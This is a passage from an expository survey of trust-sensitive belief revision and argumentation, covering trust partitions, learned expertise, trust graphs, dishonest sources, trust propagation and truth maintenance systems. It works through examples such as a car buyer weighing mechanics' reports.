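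Booth and Hunter prove a representation theorem that makes trust-sensitive revision recognisable from a receiver's responses alone. A receiver satisfies their nine postulates if and only if some AGM operator, together with a partition for each belief set, would produce the same responses. One postulate, Proxy success, replaces the Success postulate. It requires the receiver to end up believing some sentence that follows from the report, and the source would have had the same effect on her by saying only that sentence. Another, Deficit makeup, requires that if one report would leave her with only some of the beliefs that a second report would give her, the source could produce all of them by strengthening the first report.

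The proof also shows how to recover the partition. Two states are in the same cell if the receiver would end up with the same beliefs after the source fully described either one. So an observer can work out whom the receiver trusts, and on what, without asking her.

### Learning who the experts are

A receiver often has no partition to start with, because she doesn't know who the experts are. *Who's the Expert?* (Singleton and Booth, 2022) describes how she can infer both the facts and each source's expertise from a sequence of reports. Each source has a true partition that she doesn't know, and it is an expert on a claim if no cell of that partition contains both states in which the claim is true and states in which it is false. In this model, one source, such as a laboratory test or her own observation, is completely reliable.

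Singleton and Booth assume that sources are honest and that experts are always right, so a source says something false only when it lacks the expertise to know better. They also assume that a source's expertise is the same in every case, so that a report about one patient can change what the receiver believes about another. In their hospital example, she hears the following:

1. A reliable blood test shows that patient 1 has condition X.
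2. Dr A says that patient 2 also has X.
3. Dr B says that patient 2 does not.
4. It emerges that Dr A had earlier said that patient 1 did not have X.

After the third report, the receiver knows that the two doctors can't both be experts on X, but not which of them to doubt. The fourth shows that Dr A is not an expert on X, because the test contradicts him. This still doesn't prove that Dr B is right, since he may not be an expert either. Singleton and Booth therefore consider an optimistic receiver, who assumes that sources have expertise unless she knows otherwise. She concludes that Dr B is an expert on X and that patient 2 doesn't have it. They class this conclusion as a belief rather than knowledge, so she can give it up if a later test shows that patient 2 has X.

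The order of the reports doesn't affect the result, so a source can't gain by speaking last, whereas under AGM revision it can. The receiver can also reassess old reports. For example, the receiver discounted Dr A's claim about patient 2 only after hearing what he had said about patient 1.

An agent that assumes its sources are as expert as the evidence allows needs a way to measure expertise. Suppose a mechanic says that a car's gearbox is sound and its paint is new, but the buyer finds that the gearbox is faulty. One of Singleton and Booth's rules maximises the number of basic facts on which each source is an expert. Under this rule, the buyer concludes that the mechanic can judge paint but not gearboxes, and so believes that the paint is new. Another rule maximises the number of cells in each source's partition, where a cell is a set of situations the source can't tell apart. This rule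 leaves the paint undecided, because the mechanic has the same number of cells whether he confuses a sound gearbox and new paint with a faulty gearbox and new paint, or with a faulty gearbox and original paint.

Both rules fix the ranking of possibilities before any report arrives, which limits what the receiver can learn. Suppose two mechanics disagree about one car, and only the first reports on a second car, which he calls faulty. Nothing contradicts that report, so there is a case for believing it. But a receiver whose fixed ranking treats the two mechanics alike has no reason to think the first is the expert, so she remains undecided about both cars. Singleton and Booth prove that if a receiver starts with no knowledge, treats sources alike and prefers possibilities in which they have more expertise, a fixed ranking that meets their basic postulates can't always let her believe a report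 she has no reason to doubt.

They therefore propose a rule whose ranking of possible worlds depends on the reports. For each world, the receiver counts, for each report, the states where the report is false but which the source couldn't tell from a state where it is true. She adds up these counts and believes whatever holds in all the worlds with the lowest total. Under this rule, she believes the first mechanic about the second car.

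This rule favours sources who make more reports. If the first mechanic is the expert, the lowest possible total is 1, for the second mechanic's one mistaken report. If the second mechanic is the expert, the lowest possible total is 2, for the first mechanic's two reports. So the receiver also believes the first mechanic about the car they disagree on, only because he has made more reports. Repeating his claim about that car would have had the same effect, because the rule counts a repeated report twice. Singleton and Booth note that the rule violates their postulate that duplicate reports should make no difference.

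### Degrees of trust and track records

A partition allows only two answers to whether a receiver trusts a source to tell two states apart. In their 2015 paper, Hunter and Booth replaced these with a number for each pair of states, which is higher the more strongly she trusts the source to distinguish them. The numbers must satisfy

*d*(*x*, *z*) ≤ max( *d*(*x*, *y*), *d*(*y*, *z*) )

Under this condition, every threshold gives a partition in which two states share a cell when their number is at or below the threshold. A higher threshold merges more states.

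An agent can use the strength of its trust in each source to resolve a conflict between them. Suppose a general practitioner says that a patient has an ear infection and skin cancer, and a specialist says that she doesn't have skin cancer. The patient trusts the specialist with strength 2 on both questions, and the general practitioner with strength 2 on ear infections but only 1 on skin cancer. At a threshold of 0, both reports are unchanged and contradict each other. She raises the threshold until the widened reports are compatible. At 1, the general practitioner's report widens to "you have an ear infection", while the specialist's is unchanged. She therefore believes that she has an ear infection and no skin cancer.

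This method does not take into account how many sources agree. If ten general practitioners all reported skin cancer, their reports on that question would all be discarded at the same threshold, and the specialist's report would still prevail. That is reasonable if the general practitioners all make the same mistake, but too strict if each examined the patient independently.

*Trust Graphs for Belief Revision* (Hunter and Tadey, 2022) derives such numbers from a source's record. In its example, one person is inside a building with rooms A and B, and another is outside and hears reports about which lights are on. The person outside draws a graph that links every pair of states, and gives each link a starting weight equal to the number of past reports, here four. For each past report that turned out to be true, she adds 1 to every link between a state in which the report is true and a state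 in which it is false. For each one that turned out to be false, she subtracts 1 from those links.

| Pair of states | Start | After two true reports that A is on | After a false report that B is on | After a true report that both are on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both on / only A on | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Only B on / neither on | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both on / only B on | 4 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Only A on / neither on | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
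| Both on / neither on | 4 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Only A on / only B on | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 |

To get distances that satisfy the condition above, she finds the highest weight on each route between two states and takes the lowest of these. The distance is then 4 between "both" and "only A", 3 between "only B" and "neither", and 5 between any two states that differ over the light in room A. At a threshold of 4, she trusts the reporter about room A and ignores what he says about room B. This fits the record of someone who sits in room A and doesn't go to check room B.

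The result depends heavily on the threshold. She ignores him completely at a threshold of 5 and trusts him about everything at 2. Hunter and Tadey call this method naive because it doesn't compare the strength of her trust with the strength of her existing beliefs, and they also define a method that combines the two. *A System for Updating Trust and Performing Belief Revision* (Hunter and Tadey, 2023) describes software that updates the graph and revises beliefs using either method.

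The weights don't record which way a source errs. A mechanic who often reports faults in sound gearboxes loses weight on the links between sound and faulty states, so the buyer eventually ignores him even when he says a gearbox is sound. With the figures used earlier, a report that a gearbox is sound is his most informative, because he invents faults more often than he misses them. Every correct report also adds the same amount of weight, however easy it was, so he can build up trust by diagnosing obviously broken gearboxes.

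### Reports from a group

A group can sometimes know something that none of its members can. *Joint Trust for Belief Revision* (Hunter and Booth, 2023) gives the example of a sick animal at a zoo. One keeper watches it throughout the first day, and another throughout the second. If the second keeper tells the manager the animal has eaten, he should believe her, since she could have seen it eat. If she says it hasn't eaten, he shouldn't believe her, because it may have eaten the day before. But if the two keepers together say it hasn't eaten, he should believe them.

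Because the manager's trust in each keeper is one-sided, Hunter and Booth replace partitions with a list of the sentences on which the receiver trusts each source. She revises by the strongest listed sentence that follows from the report. If she trusts someone to tell birds from mammals but not one bird from another, and he tells her that an animal is an eagle, she believes that it is a bird. Any partition can be rewritten as such a list, but not every list corresponds to a partition.

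Hunter and Booth form a group's list by pooling its members' lists. This doesn't give the result they want in the zoo example, because "the animal hasn't eaten" is on neither keeper's list and therefore isn't on the group's. Splitting the claim by day would help, since the manager could trust one keeper that the animal didn't eat on the first day and the other that it didn't eat on the second. But he would also have to trust the group on the conjunction of the two claims, which pooling doesn't add to the list. Hunter and Booth acknowledge that their lists need further constraints of this sort and leave them to later work.

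They also assume that every member agrees to a joint report, and that no member would agree to a claim in her own area of expertise if she believed it was false. They note that in practice one influential member can sway what the group announces. A receiver then needs to know how the group reached its statement, just as the buyer in the last section needed to know whether the two mechanics had conferred.

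### The expert liar

A trust partition represents which states a source can distinguish, not whether the source is honest. Suppose the buyer knows that a mechanic is excellent, so she puts faulty and sound gearboxes in different cells. A rival dealer pays him to say that a sound gearbox is faulty. Widening his report adds no states in which the gearbox is sound, so she believes the lie. If she had thought him incompetent, she would have ignored it. Crediting a source with more expertise therefore allows him to make her believe more precise lies.

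Booth and Hunter say their subject is expertise, and they leave a fuller treatment of deception to future work. Hunter and Tadey also set honesty aside as a different kind of trust, as do Hunter and Booth in their paper on joint trust. Hunter (2022) addresses honesty separately in *Belief Revision with Dishonest Reports*.

Singleton and Booth's assumption of honesty causes further trouble once a lie is discovered. If the buyer opens the gearbox and finds it sound, she has to attribute the false report to a lack of expertise. She will stop believing the mechanic about gearboxes, but as an optimist she will go on believing him about the clutch and the paint, where the dealer has as much reason to pay him. If she had been certain that he was an expert on gearboxes, she would now face a contradiction, because the model does not allow an expert to say something false. *Dynamic Logic of Trust-Based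 Beliefs* (2025) describes a related problem in a logic where agents form beliefs by trusting a chosen set of data. If an agent's observations rule out every possible world in which those data are trustworthy, it ends up believing a contradiction. The paper concludes that the set of trusted data must then change, but does not cover how to change it.

To guard against lies, the receiver could start with one-sided trust. If the buyer thinks a rival dealer may be paying the mechanic, she can accept "the gearbox is sound" and ignore "the gearbox is faulty". If she suspects the seller of paying him, she can do the reverse. This is easy to do with a list of trusted sentences, but she needs to know which way a bribe would push him. One-sided trust also only lets her ignore a lie, because selective revision cannot make her believe the opposite of what he says.

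She might instead try to allow for lying within the partition method, by widening each report to include the states in which he could be saying it dishonestly. But a liar could say "faulty" whatever the state of the gearbox, so the widened set would contain every state and she would learn nothing from an honest expert either. What she needs is a judgement of how plausible it is that he is lying. One way to include it is to add his honesty to the states and revise by the fact that he said the gearbox was faulty, as described in the first section. Suppose she ranks the possibilities in this order:

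1. sound gearbox, honest mechanic
2. faulty gearbox, honest mechanic
3. sound gearbox, paid mechanic
4. faulty gearbox, paid mechanic

An honest mechanic would not call a sound gearbox faulty, so his report rules out the possibility that he is honest and the gearbox is sound. The agent now believes that he is honest and the gearbox is faulty. If she then learns that a dealer paid him, the most plausible possibility is that he was paid and the gearbox is sound, so she goes back to believing that it is sound. But ranking the possibilities soon becomes unwieldy, because each new source who may be honest or paid doubles their number, and ten such sources would multiply it by 1,024.

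A less demanding approach is to keep a score for each source. Hunter (2024), in *Reasoning about Simultaneous Change in Trust and Belief*, distinguishes trust in a source's expertise from trust in its reliability, and models trust in reliability. The receiver trusts any source whose score is zero or lower. When she observes something, each past report that conflicts with it raises its source's score by a fixed amount, and each report consistent with it lowers the score by another fixed amount. She then returns to her original beliefs and revises them first by the reports of the sources she now trusts, then by what she observed.

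In Hunter's example, an investigator at a crime scene trusts Juan and distrusts Alma. She believes that there is no crowbar in the house and has no opinion on whether someone forced the door. Alma says that someone forced the door and that there is a crowbar, and Juan denies both. Then the investigator sees a crowbar in the living room. If Juan's score was 0, Alma's was 1 and each change in score is 1, their scores now swap. The investigator drops Juan's report and accepts Alma's earlier one, so she now believes that someone forced the door, although she has seen no direct evidence of it.

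Because the score covers everything a source says, a mechanic caught lying about the gearbox also loses credibility on the clutch, but a doctor who is wrong about a diamond loses credibility on infections, where the doctor may still be reliable. A source can also raise its score with untested claims, because any report consistent with the observation counts in its favour. If the mechanic falsely says that the gearbox is faulty and adds that the paint is new, the remark about the paint cancels out the lie when the buyer finds the gearbox sound. The buyer can reduce this problem by lowering the score much more for a conflict than she raises it for an agreement, and Hunter allows any ratio between the two.

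Hunter doesn't assume that an incorrect report is a lie, so the score measures reliability rather than honesty. A receiver who kept both a partition for a source's expertise and a score for its honesty would have to decide which to change after each false report. If the jewel turns out to be a diamond, the patient should probably attribute the doctor's mistake to ignorance, since the doctor had nothing to gain. If the gearbox turns out to be sound and the buyer learns of the dealer's payment, she should leave the mechanic's partition unchanged and raise his score.

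## How can an agent reason about who said what and why they are trusted?

When the buyer trusts the mechanic's honesty less because a dealer paid him, neither a score nor a partition records that reason. If she later learns that the payment was for something else, she can't tell from his score which part of it to reverse. Argumentation theory, a branch of artificial intelligence, represents the reasons themselves and how other reasons attack them.

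### Arguments and attacks

The standard model comes from Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments*. An argumentation framework is a set of arguments together with a list of which arguments attack which. Their content plays no further part once the list exists. Suppose the buyer has heard three:

- The mechanic says that the gearbox is faulty, so it is faulty.
- A neighbour says that the garage pays the mechanic per repair, so his word is no reason to believe in a fault.
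- The garage's accountant says that this arrangement ended last year.

The accountant's argument attacks the neighbour's, and the neighbour's attacks the mechanic's. A cautious agent first accepts every argument that nothing attacks. She then rejects whatever the accepted arguments attack, accepts any argument whose attackers she has all rejected, and repeats these two steps until nothing changes. The arguments she has accepted form the grounded set. Formally, this is the smallest set that has no attacks between its members and contains exactly the arguments it defends. A set defends an argument if it attacks every attacker of that argument.

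Before the accountant speaks, nothing attacks the neighbour's argument, so the buyer accepts it and rejects the mechanic's. She loses her reason for thinking the gearbox faulty but doesn't conclude that it is sound. Once the accountant speaks, she accepts his argument, rejects the neighbour's, and accepts the mechanic's again. This is called reinstatement. It handles the undercutting that plain AGM revision could not, and the result doesn't depend on the order in which she hears the arguments.

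Accepting only the grounded set is a cautious way to handle direct disagreement. If a second mechanic says that the gearbox is sound, the two diagnoses attack each other and the buyer accepts neither. Other rules in Dung's theory would give her two acceptable sets, one for each diagnosis, and she would choose between them.

### Trust as a limit on acceptance

In this model, a neighbour's gossip can defeat an expert's diagnosis, because every attack has the same force. A graded version by da Costa Pereira, Tettamanzi and Villata, in *Changing One's Mind*, gives each argument a degree of acceptance between 0 and 1:

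acceptance = the smaller of (trust in the source) and (1 − acceptance of the strongest attacker)

An agent therefore never accepts an argument more than she trusts its source, or more than its strongest attacker allows. If she trusts the mechanic at 0.8, the neighbour at 0.6 and the accountant at 0.9, she gets the following:

| Argument | Trust in its source | Acceptance before the accountant speaks | Acceptance afterwards |
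|---|---|---|---|
| The gearbox is faulty (mechanic) | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| The garage pays him per repair (neighbour) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| That arrangement ended last year (accountant) | 0.9 | – | 0.9 |

Before the accountant speaks, the neighbour's argument has no attacker and has a value of 0.6, which limits the mechanic's argument to 0.4. The accountant's argument, at 0.9, then lowers the neighbour's to 0.1. The mechanic's argument could now reach 0.9, but the buyer trusts him only at 0.8, so it rises to 0.8.

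Recovery can also be partial. If she had trusted the accountant at 0.7, the mechanic's argument would have returned only to 0.7. Da Costa Pereira and colleagues suggest that this might explain why people in psychological experiments by Iyad Rahwan and others did not fully regain confidence in an argument after someone answered the objection to it.

The buyer never deletes an argument, so she can also recalculate when her opinion of a source changes. In one example, a judge hears an eyewitness accuse a man of murder and another witness give him an alibi. A coroner who is usually drunk, and whom the judge trusts only to degree 0.3, casts doubt on the alibi. The judge accepts the man's innocence to degree 0.7. He then learns that the eyewitness had lost the victim's love to the accused, and lowers his trust in that witness from 1 to 0.2. He now accepts the man's innocence to degree 0.8, although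 he has no new evidence about the murder.

When two arguments attack each other, the formula may have more than one solution. If the buyer trusts one mechanic at 0.8 and another, who contradicts him, at 0.6, any two acceptances that add up to 1 satisfy the formula, as long as neither exceeds the trust in its source. Da Costa Pereira and colleagues start each argument's acceptance at the trust in its source and repeatedly move it halfway towards the value the formula gives. In this example, the first mechanic's diagnosis settles at 0.6 and the second's at 0.4.

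Only the strongest attacker counts, so ten accomplices whom the buyer trusts at 0.3 can weaken an argument no more than one can, and they cannot push it below 0.7. But the rule treats supporters the same way, so if several sources offer the same argument, only the one she trusts most counts. Two independent mechanics who find the same fault persuade her no more than one would, whereas in the probabilistic calculation a second independent report raised her belief from 0.43 to 0.69.

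Da Costa Pereira and colleagues also distinguish acceptance from belief, which they calculate in a further step. For each possible state, this step compares the most accepted conclusion that is true in it with the most accepted conclusion that is false in it. The state counts as fully possible unless the false conclusion has the higher acceptance. Irrelevant information can therefore remove a belief. Suppose the buyer has heard only the mechanic, so that her belief in a fault is 0.8. A friend whom she trusts at 0.9 now remarks that it is raining. The state with rain and a sound gearbox becomes fully possible, because the remark has a higher acceptance than the diagnosis, and her belief in a fault drops to 0. The paper also puts the judge's belief in the man's innocence at 0.8, although its own formula allows at most 0.6. The degrees of acceptance don't depend on this step and are the more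 useful part of the proposal.

### Trust through acquaintances

So far the buyer has had a level of trust in everyone she hears from, but often she knows a mechanic only because a colleague recommends him. *Argumentation-based reasoning in agents with varying degrees of trust* (Parsons, Tang and colleagues, 2011) and *Using argumentation to reason about trust and belief* (Tang, Cai and colleagues, 2012) start from a network in which people rate how much they trust their acquaintances. An agent works out how much to trust a stranger from the ratings along the path that connects them, and uses the result to weigh arguments based on what the stranger says.

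In an example that Tang and colleagues adapt from a film-rating website, John trusts Mary at 0.9, and Mary trusts Dave at 0.8 and Jane at 0.7. John is deciding whether to watch a film by Pedro Almodóvar. Dave recommends any independent film by Almodóvar, while Jane advises against any independent film from Spain. If trust along a chain equals the lowest value in it, John trusts Dave at 0.8 and Jane at 0.7, so Dave's argument outweighs Jane's and John watches the film.

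The weakest-link rule is one of several. The table compares four of them on John's path to Dave and on a chain of five links of 0.8 each.

| Rule | Links of 0.9 and 0.8 | Five links of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Product | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Subjective logic | Trust 0.72, distrust 0.09, undecided 0.19 | Trust 0.33, distrust 0.04, undecided 0.63 |
| TidalTrust | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Subjective logic splits each rating into trust, distrust and an undecided remainder. The figures assume a rating of 0.8 comes with 0.1 distrust and 0.1 undecided. As the chain grows, trust turns mostly into indecision rather than distrust. That seems right, because a poor recommendation gives John little information about Dave and no reason to think Dave is a liar.

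TidalTrust is meant to match how people combine ratings. John averages his acquaintances' ratings of Dave, giving more weight to the acquaintances he trusts more. If Mary is the only acquaintance who knows Dave, her weight cancels out. John would then adopt her rating of 0.8 even if he trusted her at only 0.3, unless he had set a threshold that excluded her.

Parsons and colleagues compare the properties of different rules for combining trust along a chain. With either the minimum or the product, trust never exceeds that of the weakest link and never grows as the chain lengthens. Neither rule guarantees that a longer chain yields less trust than a shorter chain to someone else. A rule based only on length would guarantee this, but it would give more trust to a short chain of people who barely trust each other than to a slightly longer chain of close friends.

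Several chains of trust may lead to the same person. Parsons and colleagues compare combining them to weighing letters that recommend a student. Two excellent letters should be no worse than one, which rules out averaging, and many lukewarm letters should not outweigh a few very good ones, which rules out adding. Only taking the maximum satisfies both.

The choice matters more when acquaintances may lie. Suppose three accomplices, each of whom the buyer trusts at 0.3, all give a crooked mechanic the full rating of 1, and she knows nobody else who has met him. If she multiplies or takes the minimum along each chain and then takes the maximum across chains, she trusts him at 0.3. If she adds the chains instead, she trusts him at 0.9. TidalTrust without a threshold gives 1, because all three rated him 1. So a rule fitted to how honest people share ratings can be easy for a few dishonest people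 to exploit.

Trust in sources must also carry over to the arguments built on their claims. Parsons and colleagues require that an argument from less trusted sources never overturn one from more trusted sources, and they show that this can fail. If an argument's strength is the product of its premises' strengths, an argument that needs one claim from a source trusted at 0.7 has a strength of 0.7, while one that needs two claims from sources trusted at 0.8 has a strength of only 0.64, so the argument from the less trusted source prevails. Using the strength of the weakest premise instead avoids this, provided the agent also scales down everything she hears so that she believes none of it more than her own least certain belief. This scaling can make her heavily discount even trusted sources. If one of the buyer's own beliefs stands at 0.3, a mechanic whom she trusts at 0.8 can raise a claim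 only to 0.24.

The property itself is also questionable when a trusted source may be lying. If the buyer trusts the mechanic at 0.8 and the neighbour at 0.6, the neighbour's news about the payments is too weak to count, and she still accepts the diagnosis in full. Under the graded rule, the same news halves her acceptance to 0.4. A liar who is trusted more than anyone who knows about him would therefore still be fully believed in the first system, but not under the graded rule.

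### Relayed reports

A recommendation tells the buyer how far to trust someone who then speaks to her directly. In a relayed report, she hears what the mechanic said only through somebody else. Suppose her colleague tells her that the mechanic found a fault. If she spells out her argument, it has four premises:

1. The colleague says that the mechanic reported a fault.
2. If the colleague says so, the mechanic did report it.
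3. If the mechanic reported a fault, he believes that there is one.
4. If he believes that there is a fault, there is one.

The provenance of a piece of information is the record of which source it came from and through whom it passed. If an agent concludes that a gearbox is faulty because a colleague says a mechanic said so, the provenance is part of the argument, and each step is open to its own objection. The colleague may have misheard, the mechanic may have lied, or he may not know his job.

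*An argumentation-based approach for reasoning about trust in information sources* (Amgoud and Demolombe, 2014) defines trust in terms of such premises. Trusting the mechanic's sincerity about the fault means believing the third premise, and trusting his competence about it means believing the fourth. Together the two premises imply what the paper calls validity, which means that if he reports a fault, there is one. A source can be valid without being sincere or competent. In the paper's example, a doctor who is neither may pass on the diagnosis of an assistant who is both, so a patient can rely on what the doctor says without relying on the doctor's judgement.

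Their scheme also covers silence. Trust in completeness is the belief that if something is true, the source will say so. The residents of a building who trust a guard to report every lift failure can infer from his silence that the lift works. A buyer who trusts the mechanic in this way will conclude that the clutch is fine if he doesn't mention it, so he can mislead her by saying nothing.

Provenance is easily lost in retelling. If the colleague says only "that gearbox is faulty", the buyer's argument rests on the colleague alone. When the neighbour later tells her about the mechanic's pay, she has no reason to connect it with the gearbox, so she keeps her belief. The same loss can make one report look like two if a second colleague heard about the gearbox from the same mechanic.

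Tang and colleagues guard against this by linking every premise and inference rule to whoever supplied it, so one argument can draw on several people. In another version of the film example, John doesn't know whether the film is independent. Mary says it is, and Jane still advises against independent Spanish films, so together they give him an argument for staying at home. But John is certain that Almodóvar makes no independent films. This defeats Mary's premise, so the argument fails without giving John a reason to doubt Jane. These links resemble the dependency records that some systems keep so that they can retract beliefs.

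An agent can also use these links to work out how trusting she would have to be to reach a given conclusion. Tang and colleagues suggest a "trust budget", a limit on the total distrust she will tolerate across all the sources of one argument. By raising this limit step by step, the buyer could find out whom she must believe to conclude that the car is safe.

### Attacks on the source

The neighbour attacked the mechanic as a source, without saying that the gearbox was sound. *Arguing about the Trustworthiness of the Information Sources* (Villata, Boella and colleagues, 2011) proposes a way to represent such attacks within Dung's framework. They extended it in *A Socio-Cognitive Model of Trust using Argumentation Theory*, which illustrates it with witnesses at a trial. One witness calls another a compulsive liar. A third says that a fourth doesn't know enough about a working contract to testify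 about it, and the alleged liar says that the fourth doesn't believe his own testimony.

They treat "this source is trustworthy" as an argument like any other, so other arguments can attack it. A claim isn't acceptable until some source that the agent regards as trustworthy supports it. Between the source and the claim stands a further argument, "the source believes this claim". Applied to the mechanic, the possible attacks and their effects are as follows:

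| Objection | What it attacks | What the buyer loses |
|---|---|---|
| Another mechanic found the gearbox sound | The claim | This claim, if she accepts the objection |
| He was looking at a different car that day | His support for this one report | This report, but not her trust in him |
| He told a friend that the gearbox was fine | "He believes that it is faulty" | His sincerity about this claim |
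| He has never worked on this type of gearbox | The step from his belief to the claim | His competence on this claim |
| He lies to everyone | "He is trustworthy" | Everything that rests on his word |

The second kind of objection matters for relayed reports. At the trial, a garage owner testifies that another man saw the suspect park two cars there three weeks earlier. Another witness says that the man was on holiday at the time. This defeats the testimony without implying that the garage owner lied.

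If the agent accepts enough attacks on a source's claims, she also stops trusting the source, and its other claims lose their support. Hunter's scores have a similar effect, but they don't distinguish the reasons for losing trust. Villata and colleagues don't use numbers for trust because they are interested in the motives for trusting or distrusting someone.

A single reliability figure doesn't show why a source is trusted. If the buyer knows only that she should give the mechanic's word a weight of 0.4, she can't tell what should change that weight. If she also knows that the reason is his pay, she can ask whether the arrangement still exists and use the accountant's answer to revise the weight. The mechanic can also contest the reason. A probabilistic model could include his pay as another unknown, but she would need to think of it in advance and estimate how likely he is to report a fault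 with and without the arrangement. In an argumentation framework, she can add an objection when it arises.

### Starting trust and dishonest arguments

The graded systems need initial levels of trust. Da Costa Pereira and colleagues leave these to a separate module whose workings their paper does not cover. Tang and colleagues take the ratings for granted, though they describe one way of deriving them, by Yonghong Wang and Munindar Singh. This method counts how often a source has been right and wrong, and scales down the ratio of the two when the record is short. After three correct reports and one wrong one, the formula gives about 0.23 for trust, 0.12 for distrust and 0.65 undecided. These values are suitably cautious for such a short record, but the method needs outcomes that the buyer can check, and it doesn't help her judge a mechanic she has just met.

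A further difficulty is that liars can supply arguments as well as reports. Suppose the mechanic himself, rather than the accountant, says that the payments have ended. Under the graded rule, his denial has an acceptance of 0.8, which lowers the neighbour's argument to 0.2 and restores the diagnosis to 0.8, so his own word is enough to clear him. The approach of Villata and colleagues does better if the buyer treats the neighbour's remark as an attack on the mechanic's trustworthiness. His denial then depends on the trustworthiness that is in dispute, and the cautious rule accepts neither side. But he can get round this by having a cousin speak for him. If the buyer trusts the cousin at 0.7 and doesn't know that they are related, the graded rule brings the diagnosis back to 0.7.

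A deceiver can also attack honest sources. *A theoretical framework to support argumentation on information sources* points out that somebody who wants to influence a belief may find it easier to attack or support another source than to report on the matter itself. *Who to believe?* presents moves for discrediting a source according to where the trust came from, such as personal experience, reputation or reasoning. For example, if a paid mechanic knows that the buyer chose his competitor on reputation, he can say that the competitor writes his own reviews. In Dung's original framework, this one lie defeats the competitor's diagnosis until somebody counters it, and refuting it may take much longer than inventing it.

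Under the graded rule, the damage depends on how much the buyer trusts the liar. A stranger trusted at 0.3 can't bring the competitor's diagnosis below 0.7, but a mechanic trusted at 0.8 can bring it down to 0.2. Where doubt about claims also lowers trust in their source, the mechanic can cast doubt on several of the competitor's diagnoses and so make the buyer distrust everything the competitor says, including any warning about the mechanic.

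## What should be withdrawn when a source turns out to have lied?

Suppose mechanics A and B examine the gearbox separately and both report a fault. Before hearing from them, the buyer thinks a fault has probability 0.2 and each man has a 0.5 chance of being reliable. Under the Bovens–Hartmann model, their reports raise her probability of a fault to 0.69 and lower her probability that each man is reliable to 0.46. She then learns that a rival dealer paid A to say "faulty".

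She will probably decide never to believe A again, but that affects only his future reports. Her probability would still be 0.69, which rests partly on his word. She should lower it to 0.43, the value B's report alone would have given her.

Her trust in B should also fall, from 0.46 to 0.29, although she has found out nothing new about him. In this model, a surprising report lowers trust in its source. A had already raised her probability of a fault to 0.43 when B spoke, so B's report surprised her less, and lowered her trust in him less, than it would have without A's lie. If she leaves her trust in B at 0.46, A's lie will also affect what she believes about other cars. When B reports a fault in a car to which she gave a 0.2 probability of a fault, she will raise that probability to 0.40 instead of 0.31.

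If B had only copied A, neither report would be evidence, and she should return to 0.2. Her trust in B's judgement of gearboxes would go back to 0.5, since he never used that judgement, though she would have a new reason to doubt his honesty.

She can't make any of these corrections from the totals 0.69 and 0.46. Remembering how far each report moved her at the time isn't enough either. For example, the single mechanic's two reports, with ratios of 3 and 5/3, brought her to 0.56. If she then learns that he looked at the wrong car the first time, dividing out the 3 gives her 0.29. But the second report is now the only one she has, so it should get the full ratio of 3, which puts her at 0.43. She therefore needs to keep her starting probabilities, a list of who said what and where they got it, and a note of what she concluded from each report, including her conclusions about other sources.

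### Belief bases

A belief set makes withdrawal harder still, because it contains every consequence of its members without marking which beliefs were inferred. Suppose the buyer believes that a faulty gearbox means a £1,500 repair. Once A reports a fault, her set contains the fault, the rule about repairs and the £1,500 bill. When she removes the fault, AGM contraction allows her to keep the bill, because the bill and the rule don't together imply a fault.

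A belief base contains the sentences that the receiver accepted in their own right, and it need not contain their consequences. She believes whatever follows from the base, but only while it follows. If she removes "the gearbox is faulty" from the base, she also stops believing what she had inferred from it about the bill. Sven Ove Hansson, who helped to invent selective revision, did much of the work on this approach.

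Two people can have the same belief set but different bases. For example, two buyers hear from A that a car's gearbox is faulty. The first also hears from a neighbour that the paint is new, while the second hears from the neighbour that the seller repaints exactly those cars whose gearboxes are faulty. Both now believe that the gearbox is faulty and the paint is new, so their belief sets about this car are the same. When A turns out to be a liar, only the first buyer should still believe that the paint is new. A rule that uses only the belief set therefore cannot give the right answer for both buyers.

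A belief base that stores only sentences is still inadequate when two sources have said the same thing. It contains "the gearbox is faulty" once, however many mechanics reported it, so removing the sentence because mechanic A lied also discards mechanic B's report. Each entry also has to record who reported it.

### Truth maintenance systems

Jon Doyle's 1979 truth maintenance system is a program that keeps this kind of record. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) describes how it works. One component, the problem solver, draws inferences, and the truth maintenance system stores each one as a justification. Every claim is either "in", meaning believed, or "out", meaning not believed. A claim that is out is not necessarily false. A justification can also depend on the absence of something, as in "infer this unless there is evidence to the contrary".

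The buyer might store the following:

- The gearbox is faulty, if A said so and there is no sign that anyone paid A.
- The gearbox is faulty, if B said so and there is no sign that anyone paid B.
- The repair will cost £1,500, if the gearbox is faulty.

When news of a payment to A comes in, the first justification for the fault fails. The system checks for another justification, finds B's report, and keeps both the fault and the bill. If news of a payment to B also comes in, the system withdraws both. The reports stay on record. If the news about A's payment later proves false, his justification becomes valid again and nobody has to repeat the diagnosis.

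The system must not keep beliefs whose only support is each other. The buyer might trust B because he found the fault, and believe in the fault because she trusts B. Each belief would then still have a justification after all other support had been withdrawn. Doyle therefore required every belief to have a chain of justification that doesn't pass through the belief itself.

Doyle's kind of system maintains one consistent set of beliefs at a time. To find out what she would believe if B were also a liar, the buyer would have to switch claims in and out and work through the consequences. De Kleer's version instead labels each claim with the sets of assumptions under which it holds. In the terminology of lecture slides from TU Wien, a set of assumptions is an environment, and a claim holds in an environment if it follows from those assumptions and the recorded justifications. Suppose the buyer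 has three reports:

1. Mechanic A says that the gearbox grinds in third gear.
2. A friend who is an engineer says that grinding in this model always means a faulty gearbox.
3. Mechanic B says that the gearbox is faulty.

Suppose a reasoner believes that a gearbox is faulty, which follows from reports 1 and 2 together or from report 3 alone. The claim's label lists these two sets, {1, 2} and {3}. When A, who supplied report 1, turns out to be a liar, the reasoner is left with reports 2 and 3. She still believes in the fault because the remaining reports include all of {3}. If she then loses report 3 as well, she stops believing it, because report 2 alone doesn't complete either set. She never has to retract anything step by step, because the label already covers every combination of sources she might lose.

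Labels combine as she draws further conclusions. If a garage's price list is report 4, the belief in a £1,500 bill has the label {1, 2, 4}, {3, 4}. The system drops any set that contains another, so deriving the fault from reports 1 and 3 would add nothing to a label that already includes {3}. If B got his verdict from A, his report also depends on A's honesty, so {3} becomes {1, 3} and she would lose the belief in the fault if she stopped trusting A.

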